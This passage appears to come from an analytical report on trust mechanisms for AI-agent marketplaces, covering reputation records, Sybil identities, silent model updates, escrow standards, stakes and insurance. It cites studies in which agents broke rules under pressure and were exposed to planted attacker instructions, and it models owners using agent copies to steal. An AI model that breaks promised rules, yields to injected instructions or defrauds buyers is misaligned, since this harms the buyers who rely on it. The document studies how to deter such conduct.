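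Making sales public might help customers avoid bad buyers, but theoretical results differ. In Tadelis's 2002 model, society can be worse off if clients see the trade. Hakenes and Peitz reached a more favorable result, using the example of German doctors who sell their practices. Patients see that a new doctor has arrived and learn after one treatment whether the doctor is good. A practice with many privately insured patients is worth more to a good doctor, who will keep them, so good doctors outbid bad ones. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also found that competent firms can distinguish themselves through their purchases when customers see every sale.

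The doctors' case depends on what a bad buyer can do before customers leave. A bad doctor loses patients after one visit, but a thief who buys an agent's name may need only one period to take everything. Sales of agents are also easier to hide. Some registries issue identities as transferable tokens and make their sale visible, but an owner can also hand over the password or cryptographic key privately. Once-only names would discourage such sales, because the seller could not get another certified name in that market.

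### One name, many copies

Besides using several names in turn, an owner can use software to run many copies of an agent at the same time. Running the copies under one name has the opposite effect on reputation from running them under many.

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies of the same data-cleaning agent under one name. The copies can build a long record in a day. Because they are identical, buyers can learn something about every copy from one copy's work, which they couldn't do with 1,000 people doing the same work under a shared name. But 1,000 successful jobs by identical copies are weaker evidence than they look. If all the jobs involved the same kind of file, buyers can't tell much from the record about whether a new file format would make every copy fail at once.

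A shared name also discourages isolated cheating, because sending one junk file saves the owner $1 but puts the income of 1,000 copies at risk. An owner who wants to cheat therefore gains most by having all the copies do it on the same day, before the first complaints appear. The fixed cost of returning to business then hardly matters, because the owner pays it once for 1,000 thefts. In the earlier example, making the volume 1,000 times larger while keeping κR the same raises the one-period stake from 68% to 74% of the volume.

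Buyers also need to know that a copy belongs to the name it uses. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that anyone can clone an agent at almost no cost and that nobody has a reliable way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure. They propose an identity with four layers: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, cryptographic keys, and a link to a responsible human.

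The first two layers could reveal that an owner has secretly replaced the model behind a trusted name. They can't distinguish between two owners who run identical agents, because the model and its behaviour are the same. Only the keys and the responsible human can distinguish those owners. If an owner discards the keys and starts again, only the human remains the same.

### One owner, many names

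An owner who gives each copy its own name can cheat under one name while the others keep their good records. The owner can also prepare replacements in advance. Another name is then ready as soon as the first is ruined, so the owner avoids the 12 periods without income in the earlier example.

Sybil identities are multiple names secretly run by one party, who can use them to invent good records as well as hide bad ones. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. A buyer's agent that checks the record then sees a popular seller with many seemingly independent endorsements, all from the same source. Counting endorsements can't solve this, since the owner can easily add more.

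Some systems instead limit how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of fakes. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $5 of credit to a seller and its fake identities. The fakes can extend each other a million dollars, but a buyer who traces credit from people it trusts will still find only $5 reaching the group, because the smallest amount of credit along a route limits how much can pass through it. Zhang and colleagues use this property to restrict how much a buyer's agent can risk on a stranger, which an ordinary reputation score doesn't do.

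In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on records of 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million over 157 days. They rate sellers by following payments from the buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks across 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. Ramji and colleagues found their ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from collaborative filtering, a standard method that relies on the choices of similar buyers.

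That is a large improvement, but 20% of a buyer's past spending may not be much money. If a buyer has spent $10 in total, an attacker who pays $2 to look trustworthy could profit from stealing a single $4 payment. The buyer still needs to limit the size of a deal, as Zhang and colleagues do. These methods also do little to help honest newcomers that nobody in the buyer's network has paid, so those sellers still have to pay dues.

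Reid and colleagues prefer to address the cause by tying each agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see which agents belong together. Friedman and Resnick's certificates could do part of this without revealing who the human is. An owner could run any number of copies, as long as they all traded under the owner's one certified name or names visibly linked to it. Both approaches depend on how hard it is for the same person to get verified twice.

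### What deposits can and cannot fix

The owner of a forfeited deposit cannot recover it by taking a new name. The deposit serves as the compensation δ from the theory of paid commitment, collected in advance from someone who might otherwise disappear without paying.

Deposits also limit copying. An owner can't pledge the same locked dollar twice, so 1,000 names need 1,000 deposits. An owner who takes 1,000 jobs under one name should have to lock up as much, which is why Gatta and colleagues make the stake a share of the volume.

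If the reward for cheating is money, a deposit larger than the gain makes theft unprofitable even for a rich thief, who cares less about both the deposit and the stolen money. Friedman and Resnick's model of rich and poor players suggests that deposits will fail to deter wealthy cheats, but its players compare money with the enjoyment they get from a game or a discussion group. Wealth is a greater danger when the deposit is too small, because a rich owner can then repeat a profitable theft under hundreds of names. Wealth also helps an attacker whose motive lies outside the market, such as a firm that wants to drive away a rival's customers and can treat lost deposits as an expense.

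Deposits still harm poor entrants. At a stake of 68%, each $4 job ties up about $2.74. A new owner with $100 could have only 36 jobs open at once, however well their agent works, while a richer rival with a worse agent could take thousands. A deposit still harms honest owners less than an entry fee of the same size, because they get it back.

Locking up money can also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest owner bears the cost in every period, while a thief loses the stake once. If locked funds cost 7.5% per period and β is 0.95, each dollar of stake costs a permanently honest owner $1.50 over time, compared with the $1 that a thief loses. Raising the stake can then increase temptation for agents with a large volume. In the limiting case with slow-moving reputations, the added temptation never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as a is smaller than the fee f. Gatta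 and colleagues did not analyse stakes that cost more than the fee. For example, an agent that charges 3% and must lock up 70% of its volume at a cost of 5% loses money on every honest job.

Larger stakes also lead honest owners to make less effort. In the model, owners provide better service to attract more business later, and a stake makes each unit of that business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. They also found that owners make less effort as their rating rises, because they have less left to gain, and more effort as their record matures, because a good rating then attracts more customers.

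One advantage of the entry fee is that nobody has to decide whether the payer cheated. Friedman and Resnick also considered deposits, but noted that a central authority would have to judge who forfeits them, and they expected internet users to distrust any such authority.

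## Short memories and model updates

Even if an agent keeps the same name, its past can disappear when a session ends or go out of date when its owner or provider changes the model.

### Private and shared memory

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' memories by who can write to them. Private memory belongs to one agent, organisational memory to the agents of one firm, and community memory to agents that have no owner in common. A purchasing agent's own notes on its sellers are private memory. If the agent posts a rating where every buyer can read it, the rating becomes part of community memory.

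Indirect reciprocity needs only shared records. In a large market, a cheated buyer will probably never meet the same seller again, so the buyer's own notes protect hardly anyone. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) formalize this in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. Their model has infinitely many players who meet at random, live for a limited time and see only each other's records. A player's best action then depends only on its own record and its partner's. A new instance of an agent that looks up both can therefore choose as well as one that remembers every past deal.

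By contrast, players in small communities can cooperate while knowing nothing about each other's past, according to earlier proofs cited in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024). In the best-known version, a player who gets cheated starts cheating others, and the defection spreads until it reaches the first cheat. This threat requires players to remember being cheated, and it weakens as the population grows because defection takes longer to reach the first cheat. Private memory may also matter because the amount of history a language model sees can affect whether it cooperates, as the section on experiments discusses.

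### How little a record has to hold

A very simple record counts how often each player has defected. In the donation game, this record is not enough to make players single out cheats for punishment. With b = 4 and c = 1, defecting saves a player 1 and adds the same mark to its record whether its partner cooperates or defects. A player who will give up 1 to keep a clean record when it meets an honest partner will therefore do the same when it meets a cheat, and a player who won't will help neither.

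Clark and colleagues prove that always defecting is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which any player who deviates does worse. Schmid's Generous Scoring avoids this result only because its players are indifferent between helping and refusing.

Also recording what the partner did in each deal is enough to fix this. A player can then lose its good standing for defecting against a cooperator and keep it when both sides defect. Clark and colleagues show that, with such records, nearly everyone can cooperate if players live long and errors are rare. The leading eight rules also need the recipient's reputation.

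Even the plain count works if players can refuse a deal. Refusing denies a cheat the deal, but nobody gains by refusing an honest partner, so the record can ignore refusals and count only breaches. The plain count also works if only one side can cheat. If that side is the seller, the two trade as long as the seller has fewer than a set number of breaches. Most agent jobs probably fit one of these cases, since sellers can decline work and a buyer who has paid in advance can no longer cheat.

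That number of tolerated breaches is hard to set. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that recording errors eventually push honest players over a low limit, while a high limit lets a player with a clean record cheat until it nears the limit. If 1% of honest jobs are wrongly recorded as breaches, an honest agent that does 1,000 jobs will have about ten breaches on its record.

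Counting only breaches has a clear advantage because owners want to forge successful jobs, but no owner wants to forge a breach by its own agent. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, chose their record partly for this reason. But a newcomer then looks as good as a veteran with a perfect history, so the method depends on names that owners can't discard. The same paper shows that if players can erase their records, always defecting is again the only strict equilibrium.

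### Letting old breaches expire

If marks never expire, a long-lived agent eventually collects more than the number tolerated. If they do expire, deterrence depends on how much the record reveals about their age. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study markets that exclude a defaulter for a limited time. If everyone can see exactly when the default happened, partners profit from trusting a defaulter who is about to regain a clean record. That shortens the exclusion by one period, so defaulters one period further from a clean record also become worth trusting, and the punishment unravels. A coarser record can prevent this by showing only that a default happened at some point within the window it covers. Partners then can't distinguish defaulters who are nearly clean from recent ones, who have little to lose by defaulting again because they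 already face a long exclusion.

A longer memory can also leave buyers without a guarantee of good service. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) models buyers who see how often a seller did good and bad work in its last K jobs, but not in what order, and who think that some sellers may be honest by nature. A patient seller that always works well then earns about as much as if buyers fully trusted it, even with K = 1. But buyers are guaranteed good service in every equilibrium only if K is below a cutoff.

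The data-cleaning job shows why. Suppose a seller sends junk once in every K jobs, and a buyer sees one bad job among the last K. The buyer puts the chance that the next job is junk at about 1/K. The buyer gains $3 from an honest job and loses $4 on junk. With K = 10, the buyer expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = $2.30 and still buys, so the seller isn't punished for the junk. With K = 2, the buyer expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. Pei's theorem covers markets where good work costs a seller less when customers trust the seller. That may not hold for data cleaning, but the buyer has the same temptation to overlook one lapse.

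### Cairn, a shared rating service

Cairn, a service built by Chard and colleagues, applies several of these ideas to agents, tools and data sources. An agent looks up a seller before using it and posts a rating afterwards. The rating has a score s, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight w for the strength of the evidence, which is 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. A small language model can write the rating automatically after each call, so rating takes little effort.

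Each rating adds ws to the good evidence G and w(1 − s) to the bad evidence B. Both then decay with a half-life of three days, so after t days a rating keeps 2^(−t/3) of its weight. After nine days, that is one eighth. Writing n for G + B, the score is

score = c × (G + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3)

The confidence term c pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5 when there is little evidence, so one rating of the lowest possible value moves a newcomer only from 0.5 to 0.46. A seller with 24 fresh perfect ratings scores 0.91 with a confidence of 0.89. If nobody hires it for nine days, the 24 ratings count as three, its score falls to 0.65 and its confidence falls to 0.5. After almost 13 days without work, its confidence drops below 0.3 and Cairn stops recommending it.

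Letting old ratings fade works much better for agents that are rated often than for those that are rated rarely. A flawless seller that gets one rating a day never scores above about 0.72, because old ratings fade as quickly as new ones arrive. On BNB Smart Chain, where feedback is rare, most agents would have scores at or near neutral.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with honest agents, liars and several kinds of dishonest rater. They measured detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system flags most of the liars and few honest agents. F1 was 1.00 when buyers picked sellers at random and 0.94 when they favoured sellers in proportion to their scores. It fell to 0.07 when buyers used only sellers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

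The filter stopped buyers from hiring suspect sellers, so those sellers no longer received the ratings that would have exposed them. An F1 of 0.07 means that the shared record held too little evidence to warn other buyers, not that the filter kept sending buyers to liars. Applied literally, the filter also excludes every seller with fewer than two full ratings, so some buyers have to risk hiring newcomers and agents with poor scores.

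The simulations also included raters who gave everyone a zero. They did almost no damage as a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system began to flag nearly all honest agents. The change was sudden because, if everyone rates equally often, an honest agent's average rating equals the share of honest raters, which is 0.6 when 40% of raters give only zeros and 0.4 when 60% do. A party with enough Sybil identities can form that majority, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that this remains a basic threat.

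A buyer who searches Cairn for a suitable tool may also miss warnings about it. In a test on 933 real ratings, the right tool or data source appeared among the first five results only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% otherwise. This is because complaints resemble a description of the task less than success stories do. Popularity cannot replace these warnings. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, a language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 agents, and its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' karma.

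### What changes when the model changes

One type of simulated agent in the Cairn tests answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The system caught 95% of these agents within the simulated period. An honest agent whose new model fails at the job would show the same pattern of answers, but most real changes in performance are smaller.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models from different companies the same persona, memories and rules. The agents faced multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields while someone pressed them to break a rule. Gemma 4 complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. The differences between Gemma and the other two models were statistically significant, though only just for DeepSeek. Rerunning the same model made no significant difference.

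The breach rate more than doubles between Gemma (2.9%) and GLM (6.2%), a difference of about three percentage points. The persona and memories also raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and hardly affected the other two models. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent's files will preserve its good behaviour on a new model. Adding an instruction that the agent's values remained the same despite the change of model made no measurable difference.

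An owner at least knows about a swap like that, but providers also change models without changing their names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents such changes. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, about one every two months. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with a ChatGPT-5 model in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories. When they repeated the test two months later under the same model name, the balance between harmful and helpful replies had reversed.

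That name ended in "latest", so a change was to be expected. A dated version should be more stable, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one that apparently wasn't. The study used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to evaluate an agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026 the evaluator strongly influenced the agent's preferences, but in June, with the same procedure, its influence was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that only a silent update could explain this. However, a fault in the test software might also have produced the zeros, and this is a single case.

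*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes to 29 of them. All but three affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. The method detects shifts in a model's output probabilities, many of which may not affect whether an agent does its job.

Some apparent changes are also only randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but also found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. None of this research measured cheating in a market, but given its findings, it is unsafe to treat 500 honest jobs by one model as evidence about its successor.

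### Keep the record or clear it

Suppose the agent with 500 good jobs moves to a cheaper model that fails one job in five. After another 100 jobs, a plain average still shows 97% success. Buyers would be better informed if the market cleared the record at the update, but the owner would then have less to lose by cheating.

A simple calculation illustrates the second problem. An honest agent earns a profit of 1 per period, and a known cheat earns nothing until its record is wiped. The owner's discount factor is β, and in each period there is a chance h of a wipe. After a wipe, buyers treat cheats and honest agents alike, so a theft costs the owner only the profit it would have earned before then. The largest theft that reputation can deter is

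β(1 − h) / (1 − β(1 − h))

With β = 0.95, this gives:

| Chance of a wipe per period | Largest theft deterred |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 |
| 2% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

These numbers are illustrative, not drawn from a particular market. They also overstate how well reputation deters cheating, because the formula assumes that the owner can't predict the wipe. An owner who decides when to update can cheat the day before and lose almost nothing. If every new version starts with a clean record, an update lets the owner shed a bad reputation for free.

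Cairn's steady decay is a compromise that works even if nobody announces the update. If the agent above does ten rated jobs a day, after ten days the new model's jobs carry 90% of the weight, and the weighted average is down to about 82%. But the decay also shortens punishment. Suppose an agent loses all its business at first after a breach, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to the weight of the bad ratings. At a three-day half-life, the total loss is less than five days' profit, however patient the owner is. Cairn keeps every rating in a permanent log, so careful buyers can still check older ratings that now carry little weight in the score.

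### Remedies for stale records

A market could keep a separate record for each model version, but buyers would need to know which version they are dealing with, and usually they can't. Of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to, and none let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Version checks are technically feasible. The hosting service Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so anyone who noted the hash can check later that nothing has changed.

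Each version's record would also start empty, so it would hold few results at first. Pooling results from all agents running the same version would fill it faster. But Kang and colleagues found that the same files helped one model and not another, so a version's average is only a limited guide to a particular agent built on it.

Partial discounting keeps some of the old record after an update. If an update in the calculation above halves the income gap between a cheat and an honest agent instead of closing it, the largest theft deterred rises from 5.9 to 9.3, given a 10% chance of an update per period. A market could go further by discounting the good ratings and keeping the bad ones, so that no owner could erase a breach from the record by updating. But an owner who replaced a faulty model with a better one would get little credit for it until new ratings came in.

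Probation requires an updated agent to prove itself again. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for firms that run their own agents, requires them to suspend an agent immediately after a model change until it passes a new validation. An open market could instead limit updated agents to small jobs for a while. That would catch obvious failures. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Claude in a small manual test and found that one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

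Probation is much worse at catching small changes. At the breach rates that Kang and colleagues measured, GLM would complete ten trial jobs without a breach 53% of the time and Gemma 75% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 600 jobs each. The trial jobs also have to test what the agent does, because all three models promised to follow the rules in every run.

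The most promising remedy is to attach the record of broken promises to the owner, who took the profit and usually chose the model. The punishment then survives a model update, and the largest theft deterred goes back to 19. Buyers would still want a recent record of the agent's work, because an honest owner can run a bad model. A long-lasting record of the owner's conduct and a separate, fast-fading record of the agent's quality can therefore work better than a single score.

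This arrangement depends on the verified ownership discussed in the previous section. It can also be unfair, since a provider may update the model without telling the owner and ruin the agent's work. Still, the owner can choose a provider that offers fixed versions and rerun its own tests regularly, while a buyer with one job to place can do neither.

### Deposits across an update

A deposit deters cheating without any record of earlier jobs, provided the owner would lose more than it gained by cheating on the current one. The parties need to record only what the seller promised, what it delivered and how long the buyer has to object. They should store this record outside both agents, because the instance that checks the delivery may not be the one that placed the order.

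The selling agent may also change between promise and delivery. Its owner might switch models after it accepts the data-cleaning job, so that a different model does the work. A contract that binds the owner to the result, whichever model produces it, is more practical than one that requires the original model, because the buyer usually cannot check which model did the work.

Compensation then gives the owner a reason to be careful about updates. Suppose the breach rates from the compliance tests carried over to data cleaning. If compensation (δ) were $2, the owner would pay out an average of 5.8 cents per job with an agent running on Gemma and 12.4 cents with one running on GLM. Switching from Gemma to GLM would be worthwhile only if it cut other costs by more than 6.6 cents per job. A buyer who paid $4 for junk would need a δ of $7 to be as well off as after an honest job, and the switch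 would then have to save about 23 cents per job.

A deposit can secure an agent's promise only if the owner remains liable after the agent is gone. If retiring the agent or replacing its model released the deposit, the owner could take payment for a batch of jobs, update the model, and withdraw the deposit before the buyers checked the work.

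## Escrow, stakes and insurance for agent jobs

A seller who can disappear may never pay compensation, so most schemes for agent markets collect money before the work starts. The simplest is escrow, where a third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until someone accepts or rejects the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of escrow for agents. It runs on Ethereum and related blockchains as a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules.

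### One job from payment to verdict

ERC-8183 gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. If a purchasing agent hires a stranger to clean 10,000 customer records for $4, the job goes through these steps:

1. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and a named evaluator, and the two sides agree on the price.
2. The client pays $4 into the contract and can no longer withdraw it alone.
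3. The provider cleans the file and submits a reference to it, such as a hash.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The contract then pays the provider, minus any fees, or refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

The last step is risky for the provider because the refund is available even after it has submitted good work, so it can lose its pay if the evaluator stalls. The client can also name itself as evaluator to avoid paying a third party, but a dishonest client can then keep the clean file, reject it and get the $4 back. The provider can't appeal in either case. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs, but leave both to optional add-ons.

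In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one reader asked why a satisfied client can't release the money directly, which would be faster and more private. The thread also covers jobs with two linked phases, such as some investment strategies, which don't fit a single verdict. A later post describes a related proposal that adds stakes and challenges.

ERC-8183 was proposed in February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. The cryptocurrency company OKX announced in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that it had joined as a co-author. Every rejection is final under the draft, although OKX describes the standard as a way to resolve disputes.

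There is little evidence of the standard being used. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace its design to a protocol from the company Virtuals. In early 2026, they found it running only on that company's platform. AgentLux, another marketplace, has published an escrow contract modelled on the standard. Mao and colleagues also report that agents on the Virtuals platform have paid each other more than $3 million, an unaudited figure. Because those payments reportedly had no escrow, they may indicate demand for the standard but don't measure its use.

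### What escrow leaves out

The quantities in the theory of paid commitment correspond to parts of a real scheme:

| In the theory | In an agent market |
| --- | --- |
| Arrangement cost ε | Network, platform and evaluator fees, the cost of locked money, and the work of writing clear terms |
| Compensation δ | The part of the seller's stake that goes to the buyer after a breach |
| Probability of collecting p | The chance that someone notices the breach, the evaluator confirms it and the money is still there |

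Under ERC-8183 alone, δ is zero. After a rejection, the client gets its $4 back and the provider pays nothing, not even the platform's fee, which the contract deducts only from completed jobs.

Suppose a job pays $4, and the evaluator rejects 90% of junk files and 2% of good ones. An honest seller with computing costs of $1 earns an average of 0.98 × $4 − $1 = $2.92 per job. A seller who sends junk earns an average of 0.1 × $4 = $0.40. Honest work therefore pays better for a seller who can do only one job at a time. But an owner can run thousands of copies of an agent that accept jobs they can't do and send junk, earning an average of 40 cents per job. Nine out of ten of their clients get a refund but lose the time they spent waiting.

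A stake of 45 cents per job is enough to make this unprofitable, since 0.9 × $0.45 is slightly more than $0.40. At that stake, mistaken penalties cost an honest seller less than a cent per job.

It also matters who receives the lost stake. *STAKESURE* (2024) proposes compensating victims with the stakes taken from cheats, which it says blockchains that rely on stakes currently destroy. In the paid-commitment model, destroying the stake doubles the amount needed, because the proposer who met the cheat gets nothing back. With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, the threshold rises from 1.3 to 2.6.

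### How large the stake must be

Escrow offers much less protection when a seller can steal more than its fee. Suppose an agent needs access to a customer's account and its owner could take $80 from it. Write S for the stake, p for the probability that the evaluator catches a cheat, and f for the probability that it wrongly penalises an honest agent. A cheat expects to gain 80 − pS and an honest agent expects to lose fS, so honesty is the better choice if

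S > 80 / (p − f)

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the stake must exceed 80/0.88, or about $91. An honest agent then loses 0.02 × $91, or about $1.80, per job on average. Any fee in escrow counts towards the $91, because an agent caught cheating loses the fee too.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether such error rates are realistic. In its scheme, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list, and deposits a reserve to back each promise. Software records the agent's actions, and when a user complains, an independent verifier runs a fixed check on those records. Recording a session costs less than a cent on the Base blockchain.

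They tested the checks on three sets of tasks. One exposes agents to planted instructions from attackers, another has them serve airline and retail customers, and the third gives them office work. The checks missed many violations because agents often got the user's permission in ordinary conversation, where a simple program can't find it. Detection improved when the agents also recorded permissions and other relevant facts in a fixed format. These results imply the following stakes against an $80 theft:

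| Source of the error rates | Cheats caught | Honest agents penalised | Stake needed | Honest agent's expected loss per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration above | 90% | 2% | $91 | $1.82 |
| All tasks, ordinary records | 63.6% | 6.7% | $141 | $9.44 |
| All tasks, fuller records | 79.8% | 7.4% | $110 | $8.15 |
| Customer service, ordinary records | 17.9% | 1.9% | $500 | $9.44 |
| Customer service, fuller records | 59.9% | 1.9% | $138 | $2.60 |

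An agent that earns $4 per job can't afford to lose $8 or $9 to mistaken penalties. The problem may be worse in practice, because these agents broke rules by accident or under attack, while an owner who plans to cheat can choose a breach that the records don't show. The low false-alarm rate for customer service is also based on only 53 clean runs.

Users can exploit false alarms too. If 7.4% of honest sessions would fail the check, a user could complain about every session and collect $110 for about one in fourteen of them. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore require anyone who complains to post a bond, which the provider keeps if the complaint fails. At these rates, the bond would have to be at least $8.80 to make complaining about every session unprofitable.

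### The evaluator as the weak point

Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator gives attackers a new target. The evaluator may also have an incentive to accept bad work, because the reference code for ERC-8183 allows it a percentage fee but pays the fee only when it accepts. At 5%, the evaluator earns 20 cents for accepting the $4 file and nothing for rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove this bias.

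Either side may have a reason to offer a bribe. A seller of junk would pay up to $4 for a false acceptance. A buyer would pay up to $4 for a false rejection, because it would get a clean file for free. If the buyer also receives a $91 stake, a false rejection is worth $95 to it. Larger stakes therefore deter dishonest sellers but also give buyers more reason to cheat. Sending the stake elsewhere reduces that temptation, but then a buyer who is cheated doesn't receive it. As a compromise, *AgentCity* (2026) sends half of each lost stake to an insurance pool and half to a common treasury.

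An evaluator should expect to lose more by taking a bribe than it would gain. If later checks expose one false verdict in ten, an evaluator offered a $95 bribe must have more than $950 at risk, either as its own stake or in future fees.

One of the parties may also secretly control the evaluator. In ERC-8183, the client chooses the evaluator, so a dishonest client can choose a second identity of its own. A provider who suspects this can refuse the job, but has little evidence to judge by if the identity is new. Drawing evaluators at random from a large pool would help, unless one owner controls much of the pool.

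Even an honest evaluator can struggle if the work takes a lot of effort to check. If a seller left 5% of the customer records dirty, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one dirty record. If only 1% are dirty, the chance is 39%. A research report can't be checked by sampling in this way, and checking it properly may take as much work as writing it.

A market can save money by checking one job in ten and paying automatically for the rest. The stake in the $80 example then has to be ten times larger, about $909. The honest agent's expected loss stays at $1.82 because it faces a possible mistake only a tenth as often.

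CryptoSlate lists several possible solutions to the evaluator problem, including stakes, outside data services, protected hardware and cryptographic proofs about a model's output, but notes that none is a settled standard. ERC-8004, a companion standard, has a validation registry where independent checkers can post results. Protected hardware can show which program ran, but the program's verdict may still be wrong.

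### Four ways to share the risk

Four proposals differ in who pays and who judges. The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), proposed in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), adds an underwriter to escrow. In *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025), an insurer posts the stake. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a bond to pay for damage that remains after repairs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to prevent breaches by requiring a mathematical proof before each action.

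| Design | Who puts up money | Who judges | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARS | The buyer puts the fee in escrow, the seller may post collateral, and an underwriter covers the rest | An evaluator or arbiter | The fee, plus money the agent handles if the buyer pays a premium |
| Insured Agents | An insurer, with a possible deductible from the agent | The insurer, then an outside verifier | Misconduct defined in the policy |
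| Bonded Recourse | The agent's operator or a guarantor | A formula applied to signed records, with arbitration for unclear cases | Repairable damage, up to a cap |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The buyer, through escrow | A proof checker, plus an agreed "expert" for matters of judgment | Terms that the parties can state formally |

### Insurers and underwriters

ARS separates the agent's fee from the money the agent handles. Escrow protects the fee, but it can't protect a buyer who gives an agent $100 to exchange into another currency, because the agent needs that money before anyone can judge the result. The buyer can therefore pay an underwriter a premium, and the underwriter can ask the seller for collateral. If the job fails, the collateral covers part of the loss and the underwriter pays the rest. If the buyer declines the premium or the seller refuses to post collateral, the job can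 proceed only if a human agrees to bear the whole risk.

If the underwriter expects 15% of such jobs to fail and the seller posts $50, the expected cost is 0.15 × $50 = $7.50. Adding 60% for expenses and profit brings the premium to $12.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter added no margin to the basic premium, buyers insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When it doubled the premium, buyers insured 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter made the most with a 60% margin, for a net gain of 9,431.

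With no margin, the underwriter lost 1,412, which Hua, Peng and colleagues take as evidence that an underwriter needs a margin. The loss was probably bad luck, because the basic premium in that test exactly equals the expected cost and the underwriter should break even on average. A real underwriter still needs a margin to survive bad luck. An underwriter that missed every risky job lost far more, 67,483, after attracting 82% of the business with its low prices.

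The simulation overstates the benefit to buyers because it doesn't count premiums as losses. Its sellers also fail at fixed rates and never decide to cheat, so it doesn't test whether the scheme makes anyone more honest.

In Hu and Chen's scheme, an insurer posts the agent's stake in return for a premium. The insurer can inspect the agent's private logs and may hold a smaller deposit from the agent as a deductible. A user who suffers a loss claims from the insurer. If the insurer refuses, the user can post a bond and call in an outside verifier.

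Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium under three conditions. The insurer's stake must cover the user's loss, pursuing a valid claim must be worthwhile for the user, and the agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating.

The insurer's stake does not affect that last condition. It compensates the user, but only the agent's own potential losses deter the agent. If an agent could steal $80 and has a $10 deductible, its future business must be worth more than $70, which brings back the problem of owners who discard their identities. The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. With the error rates in the first illustration, the deductible and future business must together be worth more than $91, the same threshold as for an uninsured agent's stake.

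Hu and Chen give the condition for pursuing a claim as 2L + B > F, where L is the user's loss, B the bond and F the verifier's fee. This mistakenly counts the original loss when the user gives up but not when the user pursues the claim. Counting it in both cases gives L + B > F if the user pays the fee. If the losing party pays it, as Hu and Chen's rules state, pursuing a valid claim is always worthwhile.

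They ran no tests, and they acknowledge that insurance could attract the riskiest agents, encourage carelessness, or lead insurers and agents to collude.

### Repair before payment

Bindschaedler and colleagues focus on damage that is largely reversible. Suppose an agent with permission to delete some database rows deletes too many. A repair program first restores what it can from a backup. A formula then sets a payment of up to $1,000 from the operator's bond, based on signed records of how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down. Anyone can challenge the claim during a waiting period. The scheme excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, so it wouldn't cover the $80 theft.

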